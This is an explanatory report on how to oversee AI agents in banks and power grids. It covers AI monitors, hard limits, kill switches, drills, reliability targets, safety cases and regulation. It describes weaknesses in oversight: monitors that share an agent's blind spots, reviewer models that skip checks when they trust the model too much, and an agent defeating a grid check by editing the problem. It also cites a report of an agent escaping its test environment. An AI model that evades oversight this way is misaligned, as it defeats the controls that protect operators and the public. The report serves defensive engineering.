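The Financial Stability Board says that AI may have to do some of the monitoring because people cannot watch every agent in real time. In one arrangement, which it calls "AI-in-the-loop", an AI system raises alerts and people respond to them.

An AI monitor solves the problem of speed, but whether it solves the problem of missed errors depends on how well it catches the errors the agent actually makes. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 decisions, and a monitor catches 95% of the errors that engineers invent to test it. If it also catches 95% of the agent's own errors, a dangerous error gets through once in 2 million decisions. But if both run on the same model, whatever misled the agent is likely to mislead the monitor too. If the monitor catches only 40% of the agent's errors, one gets through about once in 167,000 decisions, which is little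 better than once in 100,000 with no monitor.

A bank can find out which case applies only by testing the monitor on the agent's real errors. If the agent makes one error in every 100,000 decisions, collecting 30 errors would take about 3 million decisions.

Monitors, like people, can also trust an agent too much. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models reviewed briefs that another model had drafted for a client. The researchers had inserted a wrong figure into about 30% of the drafts. When they told the reviewers the true error rate, all 40 reviews included at least one check against the sources, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they said the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no check, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. According to the time values in the reviewers' instructions, skipping checks saved 21 minutes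 per draft but caused 135 minutes of later damage.

The researchers had planned a further test on the drafting model's natural mistakes, but the model made none in 140 briefs. The result therefore shows how reviewers respond to a false reputation when errors are common, but not how well they catch rare ones.

*Counting the Bandages* also cites work in which models reviewed computer code. Removing misleading descriptions of the code restored the models' ability to find faults, but warning them about the descriptions did not. A bank could apply this by giving the monitor the invoice and the payment order but withholding the agent's explanation and past success rate. It could also build the monitor on a different supplier's model. That should reduce shared errors but would not remove them, because both models may have learned from similar data and a well-forged invoice can deceive both.

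### Limits that do not depend on judgment

Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. Gates outside the agent enforce the rules, and the agent cannot waive them. This independent safety layer can block an action without any diagnosis of why it is wrong, so it can stop errors nobody predicted. The table shows the main types.

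| Limit | Errors it can stop | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Actions outside the agent's job | Misuse of access that the job requires |
| Cap on size | One enormous payment or order | Many smaller ones |
| Cap on rate | Rapid repetition of an error | Slow errors that add up over months |
| Check against a grid model | Plans that overload a line or break the N-1 rule | Faulty data in the model, and events it does not simulate |
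| Trading halt | Sales that trigger more sales | Trades made before the halt |
| Staged execution | Errors that show up soon after a small first step | Delayed effects, and problems that occur only at full scale |
| Rollback | Wrong settings and records | Money, promises or power cuts that have already affected others |
| Safe fallback | Continued operation outside tested conditions | Unusual conditions that look normal |

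Narrow permissions are harder to set than they appear, because tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. An agent with one tool for correcting suppliers' details and another for paying registered suppliers could send money to any account. Zhang and colleagues therefore want operators to authorise everything that a set of tools can do in combination, instead of approving the tools one by one. Permissions also have to hold when an agent looks for a way around them. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Express Tribune.

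A cap on each payment works best alongside a cap on the total per hour. A limit of €1 million per payment does not stop an agent from sending 50 payments of €900,000. If the bank also limits the agent to €10 million an hour, its largest possible loss is roughly that rate multiplied by the time staff need to notice and stop the agent, or €5 million if they take 30 minutes. The bank can reduce this loss by lowering the hourly cap or by noticing sooner, and it can test how quickly staff notice. A cap also needs a program that enforces it, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit lacked.

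On a grid, a separate program can calculate the flows that a plan would cause, including those after each possible outage, and reject the plan if any line would exceed its limit. An agent can defeat this check by changing the problem, so the program must take its limits from a file that the agent cannot edit. Zhang and colleagues propose that the safety layer also examine the problem before the agent solves it. Operators would approve in advance which kinds of problem the agent may pose and which limits it may relax. For example, they might let it run two named lines 10% above their rating for 15 minutes, but never let it change a voltage limit. The approval would also cover the intermediate states of the grid and the total amount the agent may promise to others.

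Staged execution means acting on a small scale first and waiting for the result. A bank might apply a new fraud rule to 1% of payments for a day before extending it to all of them. This can catch an error only if the first stage uses the part that might be faulty. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but nothing used the new function until 1 August, so the staged installation did not reveal the fault.

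Knight's experience also shows how rollback can go wrong. While the faulty server was flooding the market with orders, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still contained the old Power Peg function, and incoming orders now activated it there too, making the problem worse. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if the systems that interact with it are still compatible with it. Restoring an agent's software from last week also does not remove a false account number that the agent stored in its memory yesterday.

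A safe fallback can take over when an agent is operating outside the conditions engineers tested it in. Al-Refai and colleagues draw on ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, under which engineers define these conditions, detect when the system has left them and switch it to safe behaviour. A grid agent might stop proposing plans when more than two power lines are out or sensor readings conflict, and hand over to the ordinary dispatch program. Detection is the difficult part because a gradual change in customers' behaviour may not trigger an alarm. An agent can also stop itself when it lacks information. Pan and colleagues would count this as a success, but a bank that judges its agent by completed tasks would record a failure and might train the agent to guess.

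### Irreversible actions and errors within the limits

The simplest protection against an irreversible action is to put a reversible step before it. An agent could place a payment in a queue, where staff or another program can cancel it until a set time. The Financial Stability Board suggests requiring one or two people to approve payments above a certain value, and having a person carry out payments so that the agent has no direct access to the payment system. Instant payments leave no time for a queue, so a bank might let its agent use them only for recipients it has paid before.

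Commitments need a different kind of check, because once an agent has promised a battery's capacity to a grid operator, withdrawing the promise may leave the operator short. Zhang and colleagues propose a ledger that links every promise to one physical source and rejects a second promise of the same capacity. This stops double selling only if all the companies involved use the same ledger.

Errors within the limits are harder to stop. Suppose payments are capped at €100,000 each, and an attacker persuades an agent to change the bank account details of a supplier who receives €40,000 a month. Every payment still appears to go to a registered supplier, at the usual time and for the usual amount. After six months, the bank has lost €240,000, and no payment has exceeded any limit.

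Lowering the cap to €30,000 would stop this fraud, but it would also block thousands of legitimate payments. A better check relies on information that the attacker does not control. For example, the bank could call the supplier on a telephone number it already had. Complaints can also help, since the real supplier will eventually ask for the money. The Financial Stability Board also wants customers to be able to challenge AI decisions. Such challenges can reveal errors that look normal inside the bank. But complaints arrive late, so they work better against small, repeated errors than against a single disaster.

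Caps and permissions can only block actions, so they also don't help when an agent fails to act, such as by not starting a gas plant before the evening peak or leaving a payment unsent. A separate program can check for missing actions and sound an alarm if, for example, a large payment due at 5 p.m. has not left by 4 p.m. Someone has to list the required actions first, which is easy for payments with fixed deadlines but hard for a rare emergency.

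### Stops can do damage too

Suppose the bank's agent from the earlier example makes 10,000 decisions a day and causes a €1 billion loss once in 10 million decisions. The bank adds a safety layer that catches every such error but also wrongly blocks one ordinary decision in 1,000. Staff would see ten false stops a day and one correct stop about every 1,000 days, or 10,000 false stops for each correct one. At €100 each, those 10,000 false stops would cost €1 million, far less than the €1 billion loss the layer prevents.

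The greater danger is that staff get used to releasing blocked payments. By the time the layer blocks a real error, they have correctly released 10,000 payments in a row. If they release this one too, the layer has achieved nothing. The bank could keep the largest payments blocked until someone outside the team has made a fresh check, and accept the delay in those few cases. It could also find and remove the causes of false stops, although each exception might let a real error through.

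Delay can also cause harm. A payment that waits an hour for approval may leave the recipient unable to pay someone else, and a dispatcher who waits for a second opinion during a storm may lose the chance to prevent an overload. A limit that is sensible on an ordinary day may need loosening in an emergency, when loosening it is also most dangerous. Institutions can write separate emergency limits in advance, so that nobody has to invent them under pressure.

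Stopping an agent halfway through a task can be worse than letting it finish or never starting it. If an agent is replacing one power line with another and a kill switch halts it after it has disconnected the old line but before it has connected the new one, the grid is left weaker, with neither line in service. The Financial Stability Board describes kill switches that range from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human control. For a sequence of switching orders, engineers would have to mark the safe stopping points and design the kill switch to bring the agent to the nearest one.

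Trading halts have both calmed and disturbed markets. During the 2010 flash crash, the futures exchange's software paused trading in E-mini contracts for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Selling pressure eased, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the rest of the day if the fall reached 7%. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days of trading, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. Neither case involved AI agents, but an agent that knows the rule would have the same reason to sell early. A short pause that lets buyers return is less likely to cause such a rush than a closure for the rest of the day.

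A fallback that is safe for one agent can endanger a grid when many agents use it at the same time. Suppose 200 agents each control a 20-megawatt battery, and all of the batteries are supplying power during the evening peak. The agents depend on the same data feed. When it fails, each agent does what its designers considered safe and reduces its battery's output to zero. The grid loses 4,000 megawatts at once, more than the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts for which continental Europe keeps fast reserves. It would be safer for the grid if the agents continued with the last approved schedule for 15 minutes, then reduced output gradually and at different times. However, a battery whose agent was faulty would then keep running for longer.

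Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically when this is simple and cheap. If the process has to keep running, as an aircraft does, a person or an automatic system must stabilise it, and failures that develop within seconds require an automatic system. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge wrote, the process should not be built. Payments and power supply both have to continue, so a safety plan needs a way to keep them running after an agent is switched off.

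### Earning autonomy and practising without the agent

Zhang and colleagues propose a scale of autonomy for grid agents that links each increase in authority to a particular kind of evidence, not to hours of operation. At the lowest level, A0, the operator uses no agent, and each higher level adds to the authority of the one below.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to reach the level |
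|---|---|---|
| A1, read-only | Retrieve information from permitted sources | Every item has a source label, and staff can replay what the agent did |
| A2, advisory | Pose approved kinds of problem and give advice | Staff can explain why they accepted or rejected its advice |
| A3, bounded orchestration | Choose which approved limits to relax, without carrying out the plan | In rare conditions, its choices reflect what matters physically |
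| A4, bounded loop | Carry out plans within limits on each step and on its total commitments | Every step stays within the limits, and no commitments conflict |
| A5, supervised | Use its full approved authority under supervision | Staff have taken over successfully in drills covering rare conditions |

Zhang and colleagues compare an agent's level of autonomy to the setting on a protective relay, which engineers choose for a particular grid and recheck when the grid changes. They would recheck the agent's level whenever its memory or tools change. Taken literally, this would require a recheck after every session if the agent remembers something from each one. An operator would probably have to freeze the memory and update it only at scheduled reviews, which would make it less useful.

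To keep level A4 or A5, an operator must also hold regular drills in which it withdraws the agent and measures whether the staff on duty can take over in the time normally available. These drills address the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, which would not show up in the agent's performance figures because staff can forget how to do the work while the agent does it perfectly.

A drill also tests whether the control room still has enough people to take over from the agent. Suppose the agent produces a new dispatch plan every 15 minutes, and a dispatcher needs 40 minutes to produce one by hand. The control room needs at least three dispatchers working in parallel to keep up. If it has only two, it will fail the drill even if both are highly skilled.

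Zhang and colleagues argue for agents partly on the grounds that the work is growing faster than the number of dispatchers. If they are right, staff will eventually be too slow to match the agent, and every drill will fail. An operator could instead require staff to run the grid in a simpler and more expensive way, with larger reserves and fewer changes of plan, until the agent is back in service. The drill would then test whether staff can switch to this simpler operation in time.

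Drills give limited statistical evidence. If five shift teams each hold four drills a year and all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Staff who know the date of a drill may prepare for it, but withdrawing the agent without warning during a real storm would be reckless. Simulators allow surprise and repetition, but as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general problem-solving as well as responses to particular emergencies.

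No operator has yet published results from such a scheme, and the levels remain a proposal. Banks could try a version of the drills by having fraud analysts work without their agent on one day in 20, which would lose about 5% of the time the agent saves. The bank would learn each month how many cases its staff could still handle on their own, and new analysts would see ordinary cases before they have to recognise strange ones.

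## How reliable would an agent have to be, and how could that be shown?

An operator that wants to give an agent more authority needs a reliability target to test it against. Other industries have set such targets for decades, but in different units, such as failures per hour, failures per use, days of shortage or hours of disruption. Copying a figure without its unit can make the target wrong by a factor of thousands.

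### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, for example by shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too far. Engineers call such a task a safety function and give it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level has two limits, which Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces from the current edition. The last column converts the hourly rates into years.

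| Level | Chance of failure per use | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

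The chance of failure per use applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as a smoke alarm at home. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the example of a function that fails once in 200 uses. If a dangerous situation arises once a year, the function fails on average once every 200 years. The hourly failure rate applies to functions that act more often or all the time, such as the controls of a furnace burner.

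Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵, without giving a unit, but the limit per use is 10⁻⁴, ten times looser. Lundteigen writes that engineers treat a requirement below 10⁻⁵ per use as unrealistic and redesign the system instead, and that some industries avoid even SIL 4.

Experts disagree about whether the standard's numerical targets apply to software. According to the software company itemis, they cover only random hardware failures, such as a worn-out sensor, because faults in a program have no meaningful probability. For software, the standard relies on careful development methods. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, argue that a safety function cannot meet its target unless its software does, so developers should demonstrate the software's reliability too. They know of very few cases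 in which anyone has. Their view fits agents better because, although a fault in a program is either present or not, the situations that trigger it occur at some rate, and so do the failures.

IEC 61508 does not currently permit AI in safety functions, according to Lundteigen. Nobody can fully specify a trained system or review it line by line, and it may behave unpredictably. Engineers had similar doubts about programmable controllers in the 1980s, but the industry later accepted them under strict programming limits. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third edition, and an IEC draft adds a clarification on AI.

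An agent can still run equipment if an ordinary program guards it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) covers this arrangement, in which the program is the safety function and the agent is a source of the dangerous situations that the program has to stop.

### Aircraft, power shortages and financial disruption

Aviation's best-known target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The European wording, reproduced by the aviation training company Sassofia (2024), sets this limit for catastrophic "failure conditions". The limit therefore applies to each way an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe, not to the aircraft as a whole.

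Aviation's limit of one in a billion hours for each type of catastrophic failure came from accident records. In the 1970s, aircraft had about four accidents per million hours, and about a tenth of these involved aircraft systems, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. That made about four system-related accidents per 10 million hours, and the industry set a target of less than one. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, each may occur only once in a billion hours to meet that target.

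The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, adds a rule that a single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If a grid operator adopted this rule, it could not rely on an agent and a checker built on the same model without showing that they fail independently.

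The FAA also accepts that some probabilities cannot be calculated. Emergency evacuations vary so much that the agency exempts evacuation equipment and emergency lighting from this analysis and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. Market panics may also vary too much for this kind of analysis.

Grid planners in North America commonly aim to have too little generating capacity on no more than one day in ten years. They simulate many combinations of demand, weather and plant failures, and count the days on which supply falls short, whether for ten minutes or ten hours. Some people read the target as 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, which is usually much looser. Great Britain's standard is three hours a year. These targets concern shortages that operators can manage, if necessary by cutting off some customers in turn. They don't cover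 uncontrolled blackouts, so a supplier could not use them to defend an AI agent that blacks out a region once a decade.

Finance has no comparable limit on how often its systems may fail. Most of its targets limit how long a failure lasts. Under international principles for payment systems and clearing houses, critical computer systems should resume within two hours of a disruption. British banks set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption they could accept, including a maximum duration. Such targets work well when a computer crashes, but an agent that sends payments to the wrong accounts keeps the service running, so the bank may not notice that a disruption has begun.

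### Deriving a target for a grid agent

Suppose an agent revises a grid's dispatch every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and the operator accepts at most one system-wide event in 100 years:

100 × 105,120 = 10,512,000 decisions per event

The agent may therefore cause such an event only about once in 10 million decisions. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three times that many decisions without a failure, or about 300 years of operation. For 99% confidence, Ladkin and Littlewood give a factor of 4.6, or about 460 years.

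This target is not extreme by industrial standards. One event in 100 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls within SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. The target may even be too lax. If the event would cost €20 billion, the expected cost is €200 million a year, and the agent would have to save more than that to be worth using. The operator also has to divide the permitted rate among all the possible causes, as aviation does. If ten agents could each cause the event and the rate is divided equally, each may cause it only once in 1,000 years.

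An independent safety layer changes the calculation. If an ordinary program checks every plan and misses only one dangerous error in 1,000, the agent may make a dangerous error about once in 10,500 decisions:

10,512,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,512

The operator then needs 3 × 10,512 = 31,536 decisions without a dangerous error. At 288 decisions a day, that takes about 110 days.

Staff have to count every dangerous plan the agent proposes during those days, including those the safety layer blocks. A trial without accidents would prove much less, because the layer prevents nearly all of the agent's errors from causing accidents. As in the bank's test, an agent that only just meets the standard would almost certainly fail. The operator could instead decide in advance to allow one error and run the trial for 173 days, which would support the same limit.

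Engineers also need evidence that the safety layer works. To show that it misses no more than one dangerous error in 1,000, they have to see it stop 3,000 in a row. An agent that only just meets its target makes about ten such errors a year, so waiting for 3,000 would again take 300 years. But the layer is much easier to check than the agent because it is a simpler program. Engineers can review its code and feed it 3,000 dangerous plans in an afternoon, though those plans must resemble the ones the agent would produce.

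A layer's SIL also depends on how often it has to act, because failures are counted per demand when use is rare and per hour when it is frequent. A layer that misses one dangerous error in 1,000 would belong to SIL 2 if it had to act no more than once a year. With ten dangerous errors a year, the same layer would miss one every 100 years on average, which the hourly limits place in SIL 1. A supplier who used the wrong column would overstate the layer's SIL by one level.

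### How a shared blind spot or a calm trial undoes the result

The 110-day result holds only if the layer catches the agent's own errors as reliably as the planted ones. Suppose 1% of the agent's dangerous errors come from wrong line ratings in a database that the layer also uses. The layer misses all of these, so its true miss rate is about 1.1%, eleven times what the tests showed, and the system-wide event occurs about once in nine years. Engineers would not find the problem if they took the ratings for their 3,000 planted plans from the same database. To return to one event in 100 years, the agent's errors would have to be eleven times rarer, and showing that would take a trial of more than three years instead of 110 days.

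The result of a trial also depends on the weather. If a severe nine-hour storm hits the grid once in ten years on average, a 110-day trial has only a 3% chance of including one. An agent that makes no dangerous errors in normal weather would therefore almost certainly pass, even if it gets one decision in five dangerously wrong during a severe storm. If it makes 108 decisions in those nine hours, about 22 of them would be dangerous.

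If the layer still misses only one error in 1,000, the chance that any of the 22 gets through is about 2%, and the event occurs less than once in 400 years. But a storm may also knock out sensors that the layer relies on. If the layer then misses one error in ten, at least one error gets through in about 90% of storms, and the event occurs about once in 11 years.

An agent that performs badly in storms is therefore tolerable as long as the layer keeps working in them, so stress-testing the layer is at least as urgent as stress-testing the agent.

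### Replays, planted faults and trial operation

Operators can replay past crises to see how an agent would have handled them. For example, an agent could receive the measurements and phone messages that reached an Ohio control room on the afternoon of 14 August 2003, in their original order. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of that blackout, so engineers would have to disguise the names, dates and grid layout. A replay cannot show how the world would have responded to the agent. If an agent sells heavily in a replay of the 2010 flash crash, the recorded prices don't respond to its sales. There are also few crises to replay, and an agent that handled 30 of them well could still fail in one crisis out of ten.

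Simulators can supply many more cases. If engineers list 12 things that may go wrong in a storm, such as a lost line, a frozen sensor or a late weather report, these can combine in 4,096 ways. At ten seconds per simulated decision, 100 copies of the agent could together run through every combination ten times in about 70 minutes. For longer lists, Pan and colleagues point to statistical designs that vary many factors at once and need fewer runs. The results cover only the problems on the list.

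Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose. Engineers might make a tool return yesterday's data, cut a message in half or put a false account number in the agent's memory. They then check whether the agent notices, whether the safety layer stops any dangerous action and how long recovery takes. Pan and colleagues cite fault-injection experiments showing that reliability depends on the software around a model as well as the model itself. A bank therefore learns only a little from the record of another firm's agent, even if its own agent runs on the same model.

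An operator can also run the agent alongside its dispatchers in shadow mode, where the agent receives live data and makes decisions but nobody carries them out. This is a safe way to run the 110-day trial, and the data contain real gaps and errors that a simulator may lack. However, the agent's plans never affect the grid, because the dispatcher's plan determines its state five minutes later. An agent that would gradually drain every battery over an afternoon might therefore look sensible at each step. When the agent and the dispatcher disagree, someone also has to work out which was right, because treating the dispatcher's plan as correct would count the agent's improvements as errors.

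Once an agent is in use, its failure record means little without a record of how much work it did. Pan and colleagues counted how often self-driving cars left autonomous mode during tests in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars did so 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo drove so much further that its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month. Waymo's also seemed to fall, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance once the researchers allowed for uneven monthly counts.

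Counting how often a vehicle leaves autonomous mode does not measure how often it crashes, and Pan and colleagues warn that the count misses dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. Judging a payment agent's safety by the number of payments that staff stop has the same weakness. According to Pan and colleagues, researchers still lack a collection of field records that links agents' failures to the amount of work the agents did, so they cannot yet estimate failure rates from real use.

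### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Pan and colleagues call their version a reliability case and recommend writing it before giving a system more autonomy. The table applies their headings to the grid agent in the example, and its entries are invented.

| Element | Entry for the grid agent |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Revise the dispatch plan every five minutes |
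| Operating envelope | One named grid, with no more than two lines out and all main sensors working |
| Definition of failure | Any proposed plan that would break the N-1 rule at any step, or that relaxes a limit without permission, even if the safety layer blocks it |
| Measures | At most one failure in 10,500 decisions; the layer misses at most one in 1,000 |
| Test evidence | 110 days in shadow mode, 3,000 planted errors, 4,096 simulated combinations of faults |
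| Monitoring | Weekly count of blocked plans per 1,000 decisions |
| Limits and expiry | No evidence about deliberate attacks; retest after any change to the model, tools, memory or grid |

An agent's reliability is much easier to show if it operates only in a narrow range of conditions. If the agent hands over control whenever more than two power lines are out, the operator doesn't have to show that the agent can manage a severe storm, only that the handover works. Al-Refai and colleagues want to develop a framework for agents similar to the graded certification used in aviation. Under such a framework, an agent that schedules repairs could need less evidence than one that changes the dispatch.

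A safety case can also turn into a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had missed serious dangers. They had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A bank or grid operator could guard against this by paying someone outside the project to try to prove the safety case wrong, for example by finding a dangerous plan that the safety layer accepts.

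### When the evidence expires

Trial results apply to the agent in the trial, under the conditions it met there. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that for the results to carry over, the mix of future inputs must be identical to the mix in the trial, not merely similar. They describe a program that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a rare combination of inputs. The combination never occurred in the program's past use, so its record shows no failures. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new installation, the program fails every time it does. In a real case they report, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

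Lundteigen notes that engineers at industrial plants may have to return to the original hazard analysis even after changing one threshold or fitting a sensor with a different range. An agent can change in more ways than a valve controller can, and each change affects different evidence of its reliability.

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent's error rate, and the layer's miss rate if the new model makes different errors | Reviews of the layer's code |
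| New tool | Tests of what the agent can do with its tools in combination | Tests of the older tools themselves |
| New memory | Results that depended on what the agent remembered | Results from runs that started with an empty memory |
| New power line or large customer | Stress simulations on the old grid | Tests of the agent's response to broken tools |
| New version of the safety layer | The layer's miss rate | The agent's own error rate |

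Replacing the model is especially time-consuming. If the supplier replaces it every six months and each version needs 110 days in shadow mode, each version spends 60% of its six months on trial. The operator could keep using the old model during the trial if the supplier still offers it. It could also shorten the trial if the new model did at least as well in the same replays and simulations, though those tests would not reveal a new kind of error.

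Urgent security fixes cannot wait 110 days, so the operator should decide in advance how much authority an agent keeps after a change. Under a cautious rule, the agent would go back to only giving advice until staff had repeated the affected tests. For agents that improve themselves, Pan and colleagues would treat each change as a repair. Engineers would give the change a version number, test it independently and compare failure rates before and after it, and a person would confirm any change with serious consequences.

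### An absolute target or better than today's staff?

Some people make a good argument for dropping the 100-year target and requiring only that an agent do better than the staff and software it replaces. If staff cause a system-wide event once in 40 years and the agent would do so once in 80, an operator who rejects the agent for missing the target keeps the more dangerous arrangement. An absolute target also needs a basis, and aviation set its own by comparison with the accident rate of the 1970s.

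In practice, though, nobody knows these rates well enough to compare them. A control room that has had one such event in 40 years could have a true rate anywhere from once in 7 years to once in 1,600 years. The agent would have to run for 120 years without such an event to support a claim that it causes no more than one in 40 years. People therefore tend to compare everyday errors, which are plentiful. An agent can make far fewer of these than staff do and still be far more likely to cause a disaster, like the payment agent that made a tenth of the staff's errors but occasionally lost €1 billion.

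When failures are correlated, even an accurate comparison between an agent and the staff it replaces is misleading. Suppose that at each of 20 banks, staff independently cause a one-day stoppage of payments once every 20 years. On average, one bank stops each year while the other 19 carry on. All 20 then adopt the same agent, which causes a stoppage only once every 40 years, but at every bank on the same day. Each bank can truthfully report that it has halved its risk. Yet once every 40 years, customers of all 20 banks cannot make payments on the same day, which would almost never have happened before.

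The comparison with staff also gets easier for an agent to pass as staff lose their skills. An operator can avoid this by measuring its staff's performance before delegation and keeping that result as the benchmark. It should also compare the agent with the best available alternative, which may be staff using the agent as an adviser.

For frequent errors that stay within one institution, requiring the agent to do better than staff is more sensible, because the institution can measure this and need not wait for perfection. An absolute limit is safer for failures that could spread across a grid or a financial system. No single bank can set that limit sensibly, since the damage depends on what other banks use. An agent with authority over decisions that could cause such failures should meet both requirements.

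An absolute limit doesn't remove the need for engineering judgment, and the FAA describes its own numbers as a supplement to it. By examining an agent's permissions and the program that guards them, an operator can often tell whether one mistake by the agent could cause a catastrophe. If it could, the operator should change the design before spending 110 days measuring how often the agent makes mistakes.

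## What do laws and supervisors require today?

None of the main rules for banks, trading firms or power grids sets a maximum failure rate for an AI agent. The rules set many other numerical requirements, such as how soon a bank must report an incident or how often a control room must reassess the grid. Most of these requirements apply to an agent as they do to any other software.

Laws and guidance bind firms to different degrees. A bank may have to pay a fine if it breaks a law, or explain itself at the next inspection if it departs from its supervisor's guidance. Other guidance is voluntary, and a firm can ignore it without penalty.

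### The Financial Stability Board's voluntary practices

The Financial Stability Board's final guidance, published on 15 October, is voluntary. According to DIGIT, it contains 12 practices, four on governing AI across an organisation and eight on managing each system. The final version is stricter about agents than the June draft, which listed human approval of certain actions among the steps that some firms take. The Express Tribune reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for approval and supervise higher-risk uses more intensively. A trigger might be a payment above €1 million or a payment to a recipient the bank has never paid. DIGIT reports that the Board also revised its advice on documentation, transparency and suppliers.

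In the June draft, the Financial Stability Board encouraged firms to define acceptable performance before they see any test results. It also suggested feeding a system extreme inputs to find the conditions under which it fails. But it left firms to set every threshold, and conceded that thresholds are harder to set for agents. It called the assessment of agents a "live area of research", because testers have to judge an agent's actions as well as whether it reached its goal.

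In one of the draft's examples, voluntary testing worked well. A large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the program already in use. Tests showed that the model did not consistently do better, and that its training data did not represent the data it would receive once deployed. The bank postponed the model and kept the old program. But the same tests would probably have missed a rare failure.

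The Board points to scenario exercises for stress conditions. A British group of firms and authorities keeps a library of "severe but plausible" scenarios, and in 2026 it added one in which a criminal uses AI agents to get around a bank's controls, create staff accounts and commit large-scale fraud. A bank could write similar scenarios for its own agent's mistakes, such as holding back payments during a panic. The Board also wants firms to share information about AI incidents and near misses, but sharing is voluntary.

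### Binding rules for financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, trading firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. It covers the computer systems a firm depends on, and therefore any AI agent that runs on them. Firms must test these systems, keep a register of their technology suppliers and plan how they would leave any supplier that supports an important function. The most significant firms must also let testers attack their live systems at least once every three years.

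DORA requires firms to report major incidents to their supervisor. They must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. Classification depends on several thresholds, including costs above €100,000 and an interruption of more than two hours to a critical service. These thresholds determine which failures a firm must report, but don't limit how many it may have.

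Near misses fall below the reporting thresholds. A bank would have to tell its supervisor within a day if an agent sent a whole day's payments to the wrong accounts, but it would not have to report the same error if a clerk caught it a minute before the payments left, even though the agent would be just as dangerous.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading come closer to demanding evidence from stress conditions. They cover any computer program, including an AI agent, that sets the price, size or timing of an order with little or no human involvement. Firms must test whether their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. They must also be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Passing the volume test shows that a firm's systems keep running on a very busy day, but not that its agent makes sensible decisions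 then. The selling algorithm in the 2010 flash crash, for example, coped with high volume but responded to it by selling faster.

In Britain, the Treasury can also designate a supplier to financial firms as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Bank of England and two other regulators then oversee the services it provides to these firms. The supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and to the firms it serves. DORA gives European authorities similar powers over critical technology suppliers. A company that develops AI models could fall under either regime, but only after the authorities designate it.

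### What American, Singaporean and British supervisors expect

In 2011, American bank supervisors published guidance on model risk that banks in many countries came to follow. The guidance asked banks to have each model checked by people who had not built it. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates. That definition describes a credit score well but not an agent that reads an email and changes a supplier's account number.

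The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. A bank's general duty to manage its risks still applies to agents, but supervisors now give more detailed advice on a credit-scoring formula than on an agent that decides when to use it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

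The Monetary Authority of Singapore took the opposite approach in the guidelines it proposed in November 2025, which name AI agents explicitly. Financial firms would list all their uses of AI and rate each by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Rating reliance is useful because reliance can change while the software stays the same. If a bank cuts a team of ten analysts to two, the agent that advises them becomes riskier, and the bank would have to rate it again if it followed the guidelines.

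*AI in financial services* (2026), a web page from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision and from schemes in which firms try out AI with its support. Examples are quicker to update than rules, and the FCA revised the page within two months.

### Rules for power grids

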